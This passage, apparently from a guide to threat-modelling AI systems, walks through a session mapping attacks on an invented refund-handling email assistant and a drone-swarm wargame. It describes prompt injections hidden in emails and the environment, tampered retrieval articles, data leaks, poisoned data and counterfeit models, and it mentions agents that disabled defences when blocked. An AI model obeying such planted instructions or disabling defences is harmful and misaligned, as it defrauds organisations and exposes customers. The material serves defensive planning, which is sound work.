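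Finally, the people who approve actions are an entry point. Besides planting a false summary, an attacker can claim that a case is urgent or send so many requests that reviewers tire and stop checking. Gekker and colleagues expect this fatigue to become a systemic risk as agents ask for more approvals. The map should record how many cases each reviewer handles in an hour and whether the original email is on their screen.

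### Catalogues of known attacks

Published catalogues help the preparers notice what they have left out. With STRIDE, a method Microsoft popularised, they check whether an attacker could impersonate someone, tamper with data, deny an action, disclose information, disrupt service or gain extra privileges. It still suits the refund function and the order records. But Cheah points out that its designers assumed the software would behave the same way every time, which a language model doesn't. Five newer catalogues deal with AI directly.

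| Catalogue | What it covers | What it leaves out or treats briefly |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS (version 5.4.0, February 2026) | Attackers' goals and techniques against AI systems, with case studies | Attacks on ordinary software, which MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue covers |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025 edition) | Attacks on predictive and generative AI, by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access | Agents and their tools |
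| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications (2025 edition) | Ten risks, including prompt injection, poisoned data and excessive agency | Messages between agents, and long-term memory |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications (2026 edition) | Ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and abuse of human trust | Predictive models |
| Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO (2025) | Threats in seven layers, from the underlying model up to the community of agents around it | Evidence of how often each threat occurs |

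ATLAS is the most detailed of these and changes quickly. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in their April 2025 paper. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 for September, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November. Much of the September growth concerned agents. MITRE also began grading the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" rating means the technique has worked in research, which is weaker evidence than an attack on a real company.

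ATLAS can also show what different attacks have in common. MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. Blocking one of these techniques could interrupt several attacks. Testers could later use MITRE's playbooks for imitating attacks, which start with prompt injection against company chatbots (MITRE, 2026).

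NIST's taxonomy is better for defining terms, since it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and already knows. MAESTRO's layers suit systems with many agents, where a fault in one layer can cause trouble in another. Gekker and colleagues cite MAESTRO as an example of assessing how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For a single assistant like the retailer's, working through all seven layers may not be worth the time.

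The preparers should record which edition of the OWASP list they used. Entry LLM07 is insecure plugin design in the older edition that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used, but system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. If the register lists only "LLM07", a tester could look for the wrong problem.

For the refund assistant, it is reasonable to check the diagram against OWASP's agent list, which is short and matches most of the assistant's parts, and then look up the relevant techniques in ATLAS. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy, reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Using a catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise if people stop thinking once they have ticked every line. None of the five catalogues would help much with a customer who repeatedly lies about damaged parcels but never tries to manipulate the model.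 Customer service staff are more likely to raise that risk.

### Adversary profiles

An adversary profile describes a possible attacker's goals, initial access, knowledge, skill, time and money. Without profiles, participants tend to assume an attacker who can do anything, which makes every attack path look equally possible.

The operational capacity (OC) scale grades attackers by their resources. RAND introduced it in 2024 for companies protecting model weights from theft. Gekker and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that red-team tests should match particular attackers. They note that commercial testers can generally imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully imitate OC5 attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the full definitions.

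| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security skills | Several days | Up to 1,000 dollars | No access or equipment in place |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to 10,000 dollars | Own equipment, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to 1 million dollars | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
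| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people in several professions | A year | Up to 10 million dollars | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to 1 billion dollars | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The scale describes only what attackers can do, so a profile has to add a motive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cybercrime. Its profiles include a lone amateur at OC1 who commits fraud by email, and a ransomware group of about ten at OC3 that seeks an average ransom of roughly 100,000 dollars. The ransomware group has little reason to chase 200-euro refunds, but an amateur who spends the whole 1,000 dollars would recover it with about five. *Toward a Threat Actor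 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes another vocabulary, with twelve types of attacker and seven levels of sophistication, which is more than a half-day session needs.

AI tools complicate the definitions, because they may let one attacker do work that used to take several. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that these tools leave attackers' techniques unchanged but let them reach more organisations and try a wider variety of attack paths. The OC levels already describe operations "comparable to" a given number of people, so it makes sense to grade attackers by the work they can do. A patient amateur with a capable agent might belong at OC2.

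Two attacker profiles are enough for the refund assistant. The first is an outside fraudster at OC1, though AI tools may bring them close to OC2. The fraudster wants money, can send unlimited emails from many addresses, has read the public help pages, and learns from each reply. The retailer should expect many such people, since trying costs almost nothing.

The second profile is a temporary customer service worker who can edit help articles and approve refunds. The worker may have no technical skill, but the OC scale puts insiders at OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. The worker might want money or be angry that their contract is about to end. This profile makes the group examine the help articles, customer notes and approval queue, which the outsider can't reach directly.

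The two can overlap, because the outside fraudster may obtain an employee's account. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering. The retailer leaves out OC4 and OC5 because it couldn't afford to defend against them and they probably have no interest in its refunds. A state looking for a particular customer's address would be an exception, and the sponsor should know that the exercise doesn't cover it.

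An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled defences when something blocked their way. The refund assistant can't write or run code, so a third profile isn't necessary unless the developers give it a general-purpose tool.

### Where maps go wrong

Some AI is missing from the inventory because nobody told the preparers about it. Support staff may paste customers' emails into a public chatbot for translation, or a developer may have left last year's pilot assistant running at an old web address. Being forgotten now does little to protect a system from attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports the view of Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that attackers' agents have the capacity to search through forgotten subdomains,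 old interfaces and archived copies of a website.

Unrecorded use of AI tools is probably common. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. The figure doesn't measure unrecorded use, but an organisation that doesn't check its tools is unlikely to have a complete list of them. To find these tools, the preparers can look at software invoices, expense claims and network records, and ask staff, without threatening punishment, which tools they use.

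Diagrams also go out of date when developers add a tool or a data source after launch, or when the supplier replaces the model. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose software that regenerates the threat model whenever someone adds a component. When they published the idea, they had tried it only with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on one simple application, and they acknowledge that the field has no established way to measure a threat model's quality. A simpler precaution is to put a date and an owner on the diagram and update it with every release. Before the session, a developer can also send an invented email through a test copy of the assistant and check whether the logs match the arrows on the diagram.

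Permissions are often wider than the documents describe. A developer may connect the assistant with an administrator's key to get a demonstration working and never replace it. The refund assistant's design document might limit it to the sender's orders, while its account can open every order. The preparers should take the permissions from the live settings and check what each account can open. They should also check deletions, because the search index may keep a copy of a help article that the retailer has withdrawn, and the assistant will go on quoting it.

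Some cells in the table will still read "unknown" on the day of the session, usually because the information has to come from a supplier. The preparers should leave these cells marked "unknown" instead of filling in the most likely answer, so that the group can treat each one as an assumption for testers to check.

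## Running the session

The invented refund assistant's permission table still has cells marked "unknown" on the morning of the session. In half a day, the group can usually turn those gaps and its other ideas into a list that a tester can work from. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a shorter format, a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour can show people what they would have to do if an AI system failed, but it leaves no time to write down attack paths in detail.

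### A half-day agenda

This agenda is for the refund assistant and about ten people.

| Start | Minutes | What happens | What the note-taker should have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 | The sponsor explains the reason for the exercise, promises that nobody will suffer for naming a weakness, and leaves | The objective, on the wall |
| 9:10 | 10 | The facilitator gives the ground rules and describes the two attackers | Nothing new |
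| 9:20 | 25 | A developer follows one email across the diagram | Corrections to the diagram |
| 9:45 | 10 | Everyone writes down attacks in silence | One card per attack |
| 9:55 | 50 | The group asks the STRIDE questions at five trust boundaries | Answers, some of them "unknown" |
| 10:45 | 15 | Break, while the facilitator sketches an attack tree | The tree |
| 11:00 | 45 | The group traces two stories backwards | Two chains of steps |
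| 11:45 | 20 | The facilitator introduces injects | Changes to the paths |
| 12:05 | 25 | The group completes the attack-path register | Six or so full entries |
| 12:30 | 30 | The sponsor returns, and owners accept their entries | Names and dates |

The register gets 25 minutes, or about four minutes for each of six paths, so the note-taker has to fill in most of it during the morning. If the session overruns, the facilitator should drop the second story and keep the full 25 minutes for the register.

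### An objective that someone can check

Brian Donohue's complaint about tabletops that end with nothing measurable is one practitioner's impression, and he gave no count. Others in Hurley's article describe remedies. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at Booz Allen, asks every client why they want an exercise and then writes measurable objectives. CYGNVS, which sells an incident response platform, advises organisers to decide beforehand what will count as success, using measures such as response time.

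Response time isn't a useful measure in a mapping session because participants aren't responding to an incident. The facilitator of the refund assistant's session could open with an objective such as "By one o'clock, we need a list of ways someone could make this assistant lose us money or reveal customers' data. For each one, we need the steps, at least one assumption that a tester could prove wrong, and a person responsible for it."

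To measure what the group adds, the security engineer spends an hour before the session writing down every attack path they can think of, then gives the list to the facilitator in a sealed envelope. At the end, the group compares the list with the register. This is a better check than counting paths alone, since a group can always split one path into three. A four-hour session with ten people uses 40 hours of staff time, about a week's work for one person. If the group adds nothing to the engineer's list, the next session can be much smaller.

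A good register isn't evidence that the assistant is safe. Kathy Hsu argues similarly about network defence in the FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), writing that a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together.

Explaining the ground rules takes five minutes. Nobody touches the live system, even to settle an argument. Junior people speak before senior ones. When someone objects that "we block that", the facilitator asks where. The note-taker records an existing control if the person can name the code or the setting, and an assumption if they can't. Nobody proposes fixes before noon, because developers enjoy fixing things and a ten-minute debate about one fix can take the time the group needs to map another attack path. Attacks that only a state could carry out go on a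 separate sheet for the sponsor.

Organisers of rehearsals keep a lot from the players. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) is for planners only, and the facilitators' slides for a French exercise in February 2025 are marked "Do not distribute to the players". In a mapping session, everyone has had the diagram and the permission table for a week, so the facilitator holds back only the envelope, the endings of the stories and the injects.

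### One trust boundary at a time

The walk-through follows an ordinary case, such as a customer whose 85-euro kettle arrived cracked. At each arrow on the diagram, the facilitator asks who could have written the text the model is about to read, and whether the person responsible for the next part agrees with the developer's account. The walk-through is useful because it brings out disagreements. For example, the developer might say that reviewers see the customer's original email, and a reviewer might reply that opening it takes three clicks in another program and nobody does so in December.

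The group then works through the system with the six STRIDE questions, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Asking all six about each of the refund assistant's eleven parts would leave about 45 seconds for each of the 66 questions. A more realistic plan is to spend ten minutes on each of five trust boundaries: the inbox, the help articles, the model's requests to its tools, the approval queue, and the downloaded attachment reader. The security engineer can go through the rest alone.

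At the boundary between the model and the refund function, the invented group might get these answers.

| Question | What it means here | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: can someone pose as someone else? | Can a stranger claim a refund on another customer's order? | Yes. The function never compares the order with the sender |
| Tampering: can someone alter data? | Can text in an email change the amount or the card? | Possibly. The model fills in both, and the code checks only the amount |
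| Repudiation: can someone deny what they did? | Could the retailer show which email led to a payment? | No. The log records the refund but not the email |
| Information disclosure: can someone learn what they shouldn't? | Does the function return more than the model needs? | Yes. It returns past refunds, which the model could repeat in a reply |
| Denial of service: can someone stop the system working? | Could a flood of emails block refunds or run up the bill? | Probably. Nobody has set a daily limit |
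| Elevation of privilege: can someone do what only others may do? | Can a customer get a sum that needs a person's approval? | Unknown. Ten refunds of 199 euros might pass where one of 1,990 wouldn't |

The question about the bill has become more pressing with AI services that charge by use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone exhausts an organisation's budget by sending complex queries or making a model repeatedly process its own output.

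Six answers about one boundary are not yet an attack path. To join them up, the facilitator can draw an attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways to reach it branch out below. In Schneier's example the goal is to open a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any one of these is enough. But a thief who hopes to overhear the combination has to listen to the conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers, so that branch fails if either part fails. Marking where the attacker needs any one branch and where they need all of them is most of the work. Part of the refund assistant's tree looks like this:

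- Money goes to someone who isn't owed it. Either of these is enough:
  - The assistant pays without a person's approval. The attacker needs both of these:
    - The model asks for a refund it shouldn't, because of a hidden instruction in an email, a changed help article, a misread receipt or a customer's lie.
    - The refund function checks only the amount of each refund.
  - A reviewer approves a false claim above 200 euros. The attacker needs both of these:
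    - The claim reaches the queue with a convincing summary.
    - The reviewer doesn't open the original email.

Four attacks on the model depend on the same weakness in the refund function. A tester can check that weakness once by sending false requests straight to the function in a test environment. If the developers then make the function check that the order belongs to the sender, strangers can no longer claim refunds on other people's orders, though fraudsters can still lie about their own orders.

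STRIDE's main strength is that it makes the group look at parts of the system that nobody finds interesting. Like the published catalogues, it tends to miss the attack in which a customer lies about ten parcels, because no single email or payment breaks a rule. In this session, someone in customer service wrote that attack on a card during the ten minutes of silence.

### Tracing a story backwards

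The other way to find attack paths is to start with a harm and work backward. The facilitator tells the group that a woman has phoned the retailer because a man she has been avoiding turned up at her new flat and knew what she had ordered last week. The facilitator then asks what must have been true just before that, and repeats the question for each answer until the group reaches something an outsider could do.

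1. The man had her address and her order. They could have come from the order records, the customer notes, the courier's agent or a reply from the assistant. The group takes the reply.
2. The assistant wrote the address in an email to him. So it had opened her order while it was handling his message.
3. It could open her order because its account can open every order, and only the system prompt tells the model not to.
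4. The model ignored that rule because he wrote as her husband, gave an order number and asked where the parcel was going.
5. He had the order number from an old parcel label.

Each answer leaves alternatives the group didn't follow. For example, if order numbers run in sequence, the attacker could have guessed one. The note-taker lists these alternatives so someone can return to them.

Good endings can come from frauds that customer service staff remember or from published exercises. *AI & Cyber* (2025) is a set of slides from a crisis exercise that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The slides describe the whole attack for facilitators. An attacker gains access to a fictional airport's systems before play begins, moves through the network, poisons training data and later triggers a backdoor. In a parallel story for the same exercise, attackers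 use a flaw in open-source office software to steal confidential files and blackmail the affected companies. To practise the backwards method, a facilitator can give colleagues only the ending at the airport, let them work out the chain, and compare it with ANSSI's version.

A vivid ending helps people concentrate but makes them forget other endings, so the agenda has two stories, one about an address and one about money. A drone wargame at Carnegie Mellon used the more systematic method of choosing endings from an agreed list of losses.

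Injects come after the stories. An inject is a new piece of information that the facilitator introduces during the session. In rehearsals, injects often make the response harder. Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe told Hurley about one in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. That would add nothing to a mapping session, where an inject should change what the attacker can do or remove a control that the group has been relying on. The facilitator might use these:

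- "The supplier replaced the model last night." The group has to find which controls depended on how the old model behaved.
- "The refund limit is now 1,000 euros." Paths that someone called too much trouble for 200 euros may look different.
- "It's 27 December, and the approval queue is four times its usual length." Jones says a country would attack a utility during a storm, when it is weakest, and the week after Christmas is the retailer's storm.
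- "You've cut off the assistant's access to order records. What can it still learn from the courier's agent?"

An agent that can use several tools and connected services may keep acting after someone isolates one machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this problem from a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

Card decks can help a group doing this for the first time. In Elevation of Privilege, which Adam Shostack designed at Microsoft, the six suits are the six STRIDE categories, and players score by explaining how the threat on a card applies to their own diagram. The game could replace the 50 minutes of questions, but its cards describe ordinary software, so the facilitator would have to add cards about prompts and retrieved documents. Donohue recommends a different game, Backdoors & Breaches by Black Hills Information Security,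 to people who want to lead tabletops. One player secretly holds cards that describe an attack, and the others choose ways to investigate and roll a 20-sided die to see whether they work. Players rehearse an incident, so they learn how attacks fit together but don't produce a list of ways into their own system.

### CISA's exercises in 2024

The best-documented AI tabletops are two that CISA held in 2024. Both rehearsed the response to an incident, so they can supply a scenario for a mapping session but not a method. The first, in June, brought more than 50 AI experts from companies and government to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. Participants included OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. The aim was to practise working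 together and sharing information after an attack on an AI system.

The session had three modules. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reported that the organisers kept some government participants out of the first two, then brought them in for the third to see how companies would work with newcomers mid-incident. In the scenario, attackers got past an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its email system.

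CISA published the scenario document that the players used, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, the security information service for US water utilities. In the scenario, poisoned data causes an email filter to miss threats, and a counterfeit model leaks company data. The players discussed whom to tell and what to share. For a mapping exercise, a team can break the same scenario into steps, each with a question that a tester could answer.

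| Step | Question for a tester |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets misleading examples into the data from which the filter learns | Can an outsider get emails of their choosing into that data, and how many? |
| The company retrains the filter | Does anyone compare the new filter with the old one before switching over? |
| The filter lets malicious emails through | Does a copy of the filter, trained on planted examples, pass emails that the live one stops? |
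| Someone installs the counterfeit model | Would a developer, or an automatic update, accept a file from a publisher with a similar name? |
| The model sends company data out | Can the machine that runs the model connect to an unfamiliar address, and does anyone get an alert? |

A tester can answer the last question without building a counterfeit model, by running a harmless script on the same machine and seeing whether it gets through. The tester should also ask whether the company kept a clean copy of the filter for recovery, because MITRE lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among the things attackers leave behind to keep their access after restarts and password changes.

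In September 2024, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hosted the second exercise, on an incident in the financial sector. The exercise tested a draft of the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* with AI companies and critical-infrastructure firms that were adopting AI. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with that information.

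By Donohue's standard, the results are mixed. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* are to explore, examine, identify and assess, and exploring, at least, seems hard to fail at. But the exercises had a definite product, and the second one tested it. CISA's announcements quote participants' praise and don't mention any problems during the exercises.

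Lucas was more critical in *Thoughts*, his notes on the exercise. He thought CISA had run it very well and should hold more, but he found "information sharing" too broad a problem, because a cloud company, a security vendor and the Justice Department have different data and different reasons to keep quiet. He suspected that companies already had channels and had judged that the risks of sharing outweighed the benefits. He also doubted that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, by another participant, put more weight on the AI supply chain, since attackers increasingly target open-source models and libraries. The two views are compatible, because a counterfeit model is a new kind of file but slipping malicious files into software is an old technique.

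CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. In September 2025 its page on the series still listed only the two exercises and described the playbook as forthcoming. In May 2026 CISA and agencies from four allied countries issued guidance on adopting AI agents. That October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including drills and simulations of incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. The document doesn't count an agent that obeys a prompt injection as the main cause of such an incident, because someone did instruct it. If a stranger used a hidden instruction to make the refund assistant pay out, the incident would therefore fall outside the document's definition and count as an ordinary cyberattack.

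CISA's newer exercise plans focus on recovery. Its acting director said on 13 October 2026 that the agency was preparing to launch a tabletop programme to help infrastructure operators isolate compromised systems and restore essential services after any cyberattack (MeriTalk, *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*). A strategy that CISA released two weeks later includes plans to modernise its exercises (MeriTalk, *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*). CISA's role in federal AI policy is less clear. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussions of the new group, and experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Organisations can still use CISA's AI scenario from June 2024, but it is older than most of the AI agents now in use.

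### The attack-path register

The attack-path register has one row per path, with columns for the path's name, steps, assumptions, existing controls, evidence and owner. The steps run from the attacker's first action to the harm, one action per step. Assumptions are conditions that the steps depend on but nobody in the room can prove. Existing controls are limits that someone has located in code, settings or a procedure. The evidence column separates what someone has looked up from what someone remembers. The owner is one person, with a date for answering or fixing the entry.

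Assumptions take the most care to write because they need to be specific enough to test. "The model may be vulnerable to prompt injection" is too vague, but a tester can check "The payment service will send a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order" with one test payment.

The invented session produces six paths.

| Path | Steps | Assumptions | Existing controls | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
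| P1: instructions hidden in a customer email trigger a refund | 1. A fraudster hides an instruction in an email. 2. The model obeys it and requests 190 euros for a new card. 3. The refund function passes the request on. 4. The payment service pays | The model obeys hidden text at least occasionally; the payment service accepts a new card | 200-euro limit in code; a warning in the system prompt | A developer remembers trying two such emails before launch; no notes | Application lead, 14 June |
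| P2: a tampered help article changes the refund policy | 1. An attacker logs in with an employee's reused password. 2. They edit the article on damaged goods so that no claim needs a photograph. 3. The assistant retrieves the article and pays claims it should refuse | Edits go live without review; the model trusts the article over its standing instructions | Edit history | Settings show twelve editors and no review step | Customer service manager, 7 June |
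| P3: over-broad database access exposes other customers' orders | 1. A stranger writes as a customer's husband and gives her order number. 2. The model opens the order. 3. The reply contains her address | The model will break the rule in its system prompt; nothing checks replies before they go out | The system prompt | Settings show that the account can open every order | Operations lead, 3 June |
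| P4: a counterfeit model or plug-in update | 1. An attacker publishes a copy of the attachment reader under a similar name, or takes over its publisher's account. 2. The retailer installs it. 3. It misreads receipts or sends customers' photographs elsewhere | Nobody checks where the file came from; the server can reach any outside address | None that anyone could name | The inventory gives no fixed version for the reader | Security engineer, 14 June |
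| P5: many refunds just under the approval limit | 1. A fraudster reports damaged goods from several email addresses. 2. Each claim is between 180 and 199 euros. 3. The assistant pays every one | Nobody adds up refunds by customer, card or delivery address | 200-euro limit on each refund | "Unknown" in the permission table; past refunds not yet checked | Product owner, 7 June |
| P6: staff approve requests unread | 1. A fraudster claims 600 euros and says the matter is urgent. 2. The model repeats the story in its summary. 3. A reviewer approves it without opening the email | Reviewers rarely open the original; the summary doesn't mark which facts the assistant has checked | A person's approval above 200 euros | A reviewer says she handles 60 cases an hour in busy weeks | Customer service manager, 14 June |

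A reviewer who handles sixty cases an hour has one minute for each, including the three clicks to reach the email. The queue's log probably records how long each case stayed open, so the owner of P6 can replace the reviewer's recollection with a measured time in an afternoon. P5 can also be checked against existing records, because a search of last quarter's refunds would show whether anyone is already doing it.

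The paths can also combine. The tampered article in P2 would make the claims in P5 easier, and a fraudster who has read other people's orders through P3 would write more convincing emails for P1. The note-taker should record such links in the steps instead of adding a new path for each combination, or the register will soon be too long to use.

The register omits poisoned training data, which is half of the June scenario, because the retailer in this example has collected past emails for fine-tuning but hasn't yet trained on them. That risk goes on a short list of reasons to reopen the exercise. The register also has no priority column, because scoring the paths is a separate job and people argue less about what could happen when they aren't also arguing about what matters most.

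CISA's technique of holding some participants back until the third module is useful here. A tester who missed the morning can join at 12:05 and read each entry aloud. Whenever the tester has to ask what a step means, the note-taker rewrites it while the people who can explain it are still in the room.

The sponsor comes back at 12:30. Each owner reads out their path and says what they will do by the date, and the facilitator opens the security engineer's envelope. Then the sponsor asks whether anything can't wait for the red-team tests. P3 can't, because the settings already show that the assistant's account can open every order. The team can restrict the account without first proving that a stranger could get the model to misuse it, and the tests can check afterwards whether the restriction works.

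The facilitator ends by asking each person what they would try if they were the attacker and had only the weekend. Someone who has been quiet all morning may well answer. The next day, the note-taker sends out the register and gives owners two days to correct the facts. Owners can't delete an attack path, even if they are sure nobody would try it.

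## Working backwards from losses: a drone wargame at Carnegie Mellon

In the refund assistant's session, the facilitator chose which harms the group would trace backwards, so a harm the facilitator didn't think of got no story and perhaps no entry in the register. System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) reduces that risk by having the group agree on a list of losses before anyone talks about attacks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute have used it in a drone wargame, one of the few published exercises in which people mapped attacks on an AI system.

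### The four steps of STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec grew out of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and self-driving cars. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that STPA assumes accidents can happen when parts interact badly, even if none of them has failed. The fraudster who claims for ten damaged parcels is a similar case, because every part of the refund assistant works as designed.

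William Young and Nancy Leveson extended the method to deliberate attacks. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, describe four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is damage to something valuable that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. If the refund assistant can request a refund on an order that isn't the sender's, that is a hazard. It does no harm until a dishonest person writes in.
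2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The customer service manager sets rules for the assistant, the assistant sends requests to the refund function, and the refund function instructs the payment service. Confirmations and reports travel the other way.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A control action is a command in the diagram, and it is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in some particular situation.
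4. Find the attacks. For each unsafe control action, the analysts ask what could make it happen. They also ask what could keep a correct command from having its proper effect, such as a payment service that sends the money to a different card.

The control structure looks a little like the data-flow diagram, which shows where information goes, but it also shows where a controller needs information and doesn't get it. In the refund assistant example, nobody receives a report of refunds per customer, so nobody is in a position to stop the ten-parcel fraud.

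The third step uses a fixed set of questions. This is how they might apply to two of the invented assistant's commands.

| How a command can be unsafe | Request a refund | Pass a case to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it shouldn't | The assistant requests a refund on a stranger's order | The assistant passes on a false claim with a convincing summary |
| Nobody gives it when it's needed | The assistant refuses an honest customer | The assistant settles a suspicious claim by itself |
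| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays before the courier confirms the damage | A reviewer sees the case after the money has gone |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant repeats the request while the payment service is slow | The assistant sends so many cases that reviewers stop reading them |

Attackers appear only in the fourth step. Yu and colleagues think this is an advantage, because controlling one vulnerability may stop several threats, including ones nobody has thought of. They compare it to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. I think they are right about repairs, but the approach is less helpful for planning tests, because a wall doesn't stop someone who bribes the guard, and testers need to know which methods of attack to try. The group still needs adversary profiles, but it can leave them until it knows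 what it is protecting.

### Two teams and a drone swarm

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham present the wargame in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides from March 2026. The imagined system is a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base. One human operator supervises the whole swarm by instructing an AI agent, which sends mission commands to the flight control software. A computer vision model looks for people and objects in the sensor data, and the operator receives alerts.

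A defending team, Blue, knew how the system worked and used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. An attacking team, Red, had incomplete knowledge of the system and used a modified version of the same four steps.

| Step | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Listed what the system must prevent | Chose the losses and hazards an attacker would want to cause |
| Control structure | Drew the actual one | Worked out what any such system would have to do |
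| Unsafe control actions | Looked for commands that could lead to hazards | Did the same without seeing the design |
| Attacks | Preferred defences that would work in several scenarios | Preferred attacks that would work however Blue had built the system, and listed what they would need to scout first |

For the second step, Red used a method, which the slides credit to Poh, that starts from responsibilities instead of components. Red reasoned that a surveillance drone must make a mission plan, turn the plan into actions, stay on course without losing stability, avoid obstacles, and recognise and remember what it should report. Blue's system had all five responsibilities. Walsh and colleagues conclude that outsiders can identify a system's essential responsibilities without seeing inside it. These five are very general, though, and it would be surprising if a surveillance drone lacked any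 of them.

The teams named the same four losses. Blue listed loss of life first, followed by equipment, the mission and sensitive information. Red listed sensitive information first, then the mission, life and equipment. If the order reflects priorities, defenders who spend their budget in the order of their own list will protect sensitive information last, although attackers want it most. The teams also listed mostly the same hazards, but only Red included the possibility that a drone could become uncontrollable.

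### Twenty-one attacks

Red proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, 11 were ones Blue hadn't anticipated, and 10 succeeded at least partly. The ten are split into groups of three and seven, probably three full successes and seven partial ones. The slides name only 20 attacks, and Walsh and colleagues don't explain why. The unnamed one may be the attack that wasn't relevant.

Red's 20 proposals include stringing wires less than a millimetre thick in a drone's path, draining its battery, jamming its radio, using mirrors to confuse its laser sensors, and flooding the operator with alerts from many drones at once. Only about five directly attack the vision model or the language model. One of these places a prompt injection in the physical environment, and another uses false alarms to corrupt the language model's memory. This fits the claim by Walsh and colleagues that STPA-Sec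 makes red teams look at the whole system. By contrast, in the academic papers that Sinha and colleagues counted, AI red teams always attacked an AI component.

Walsh and colleagues also conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. Their results support this less strongly, since Blue anticipated fewer than half of them. Blue might have done worse with another method, but no other team tried one.

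It would be more useful to know how many of the 11 unanticipated attacks succeeded, but the slides don't include that figure. Based on the published totals, it could be anything from none to ten. None would mean that Blue's general defences stopped attacks nobody on the team had imagined, which is what STPA-Sec is meant to achieve, while ten would mean that those defences did little against attacks Blue hadn't planned for.

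### Three attacks on the same alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in more detail. All three aim to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In one, the intruders dress as friendly soldiers, since the system mustn't raise an alarm about the base's own people. Blue had planned to identify friendly forces with AprilTags, which are printed markers, like simple QR codes, that a camera can recognise. The attack fails, according to the slides. I would treat that outcome as an assumption, because AprilTag patterns are public and an intruder could print and wear one unless Blue has a further check. An attack-path register would list the assumption as "Intruders can't obtain or copy a valid tag", and a tester could try to copy one.

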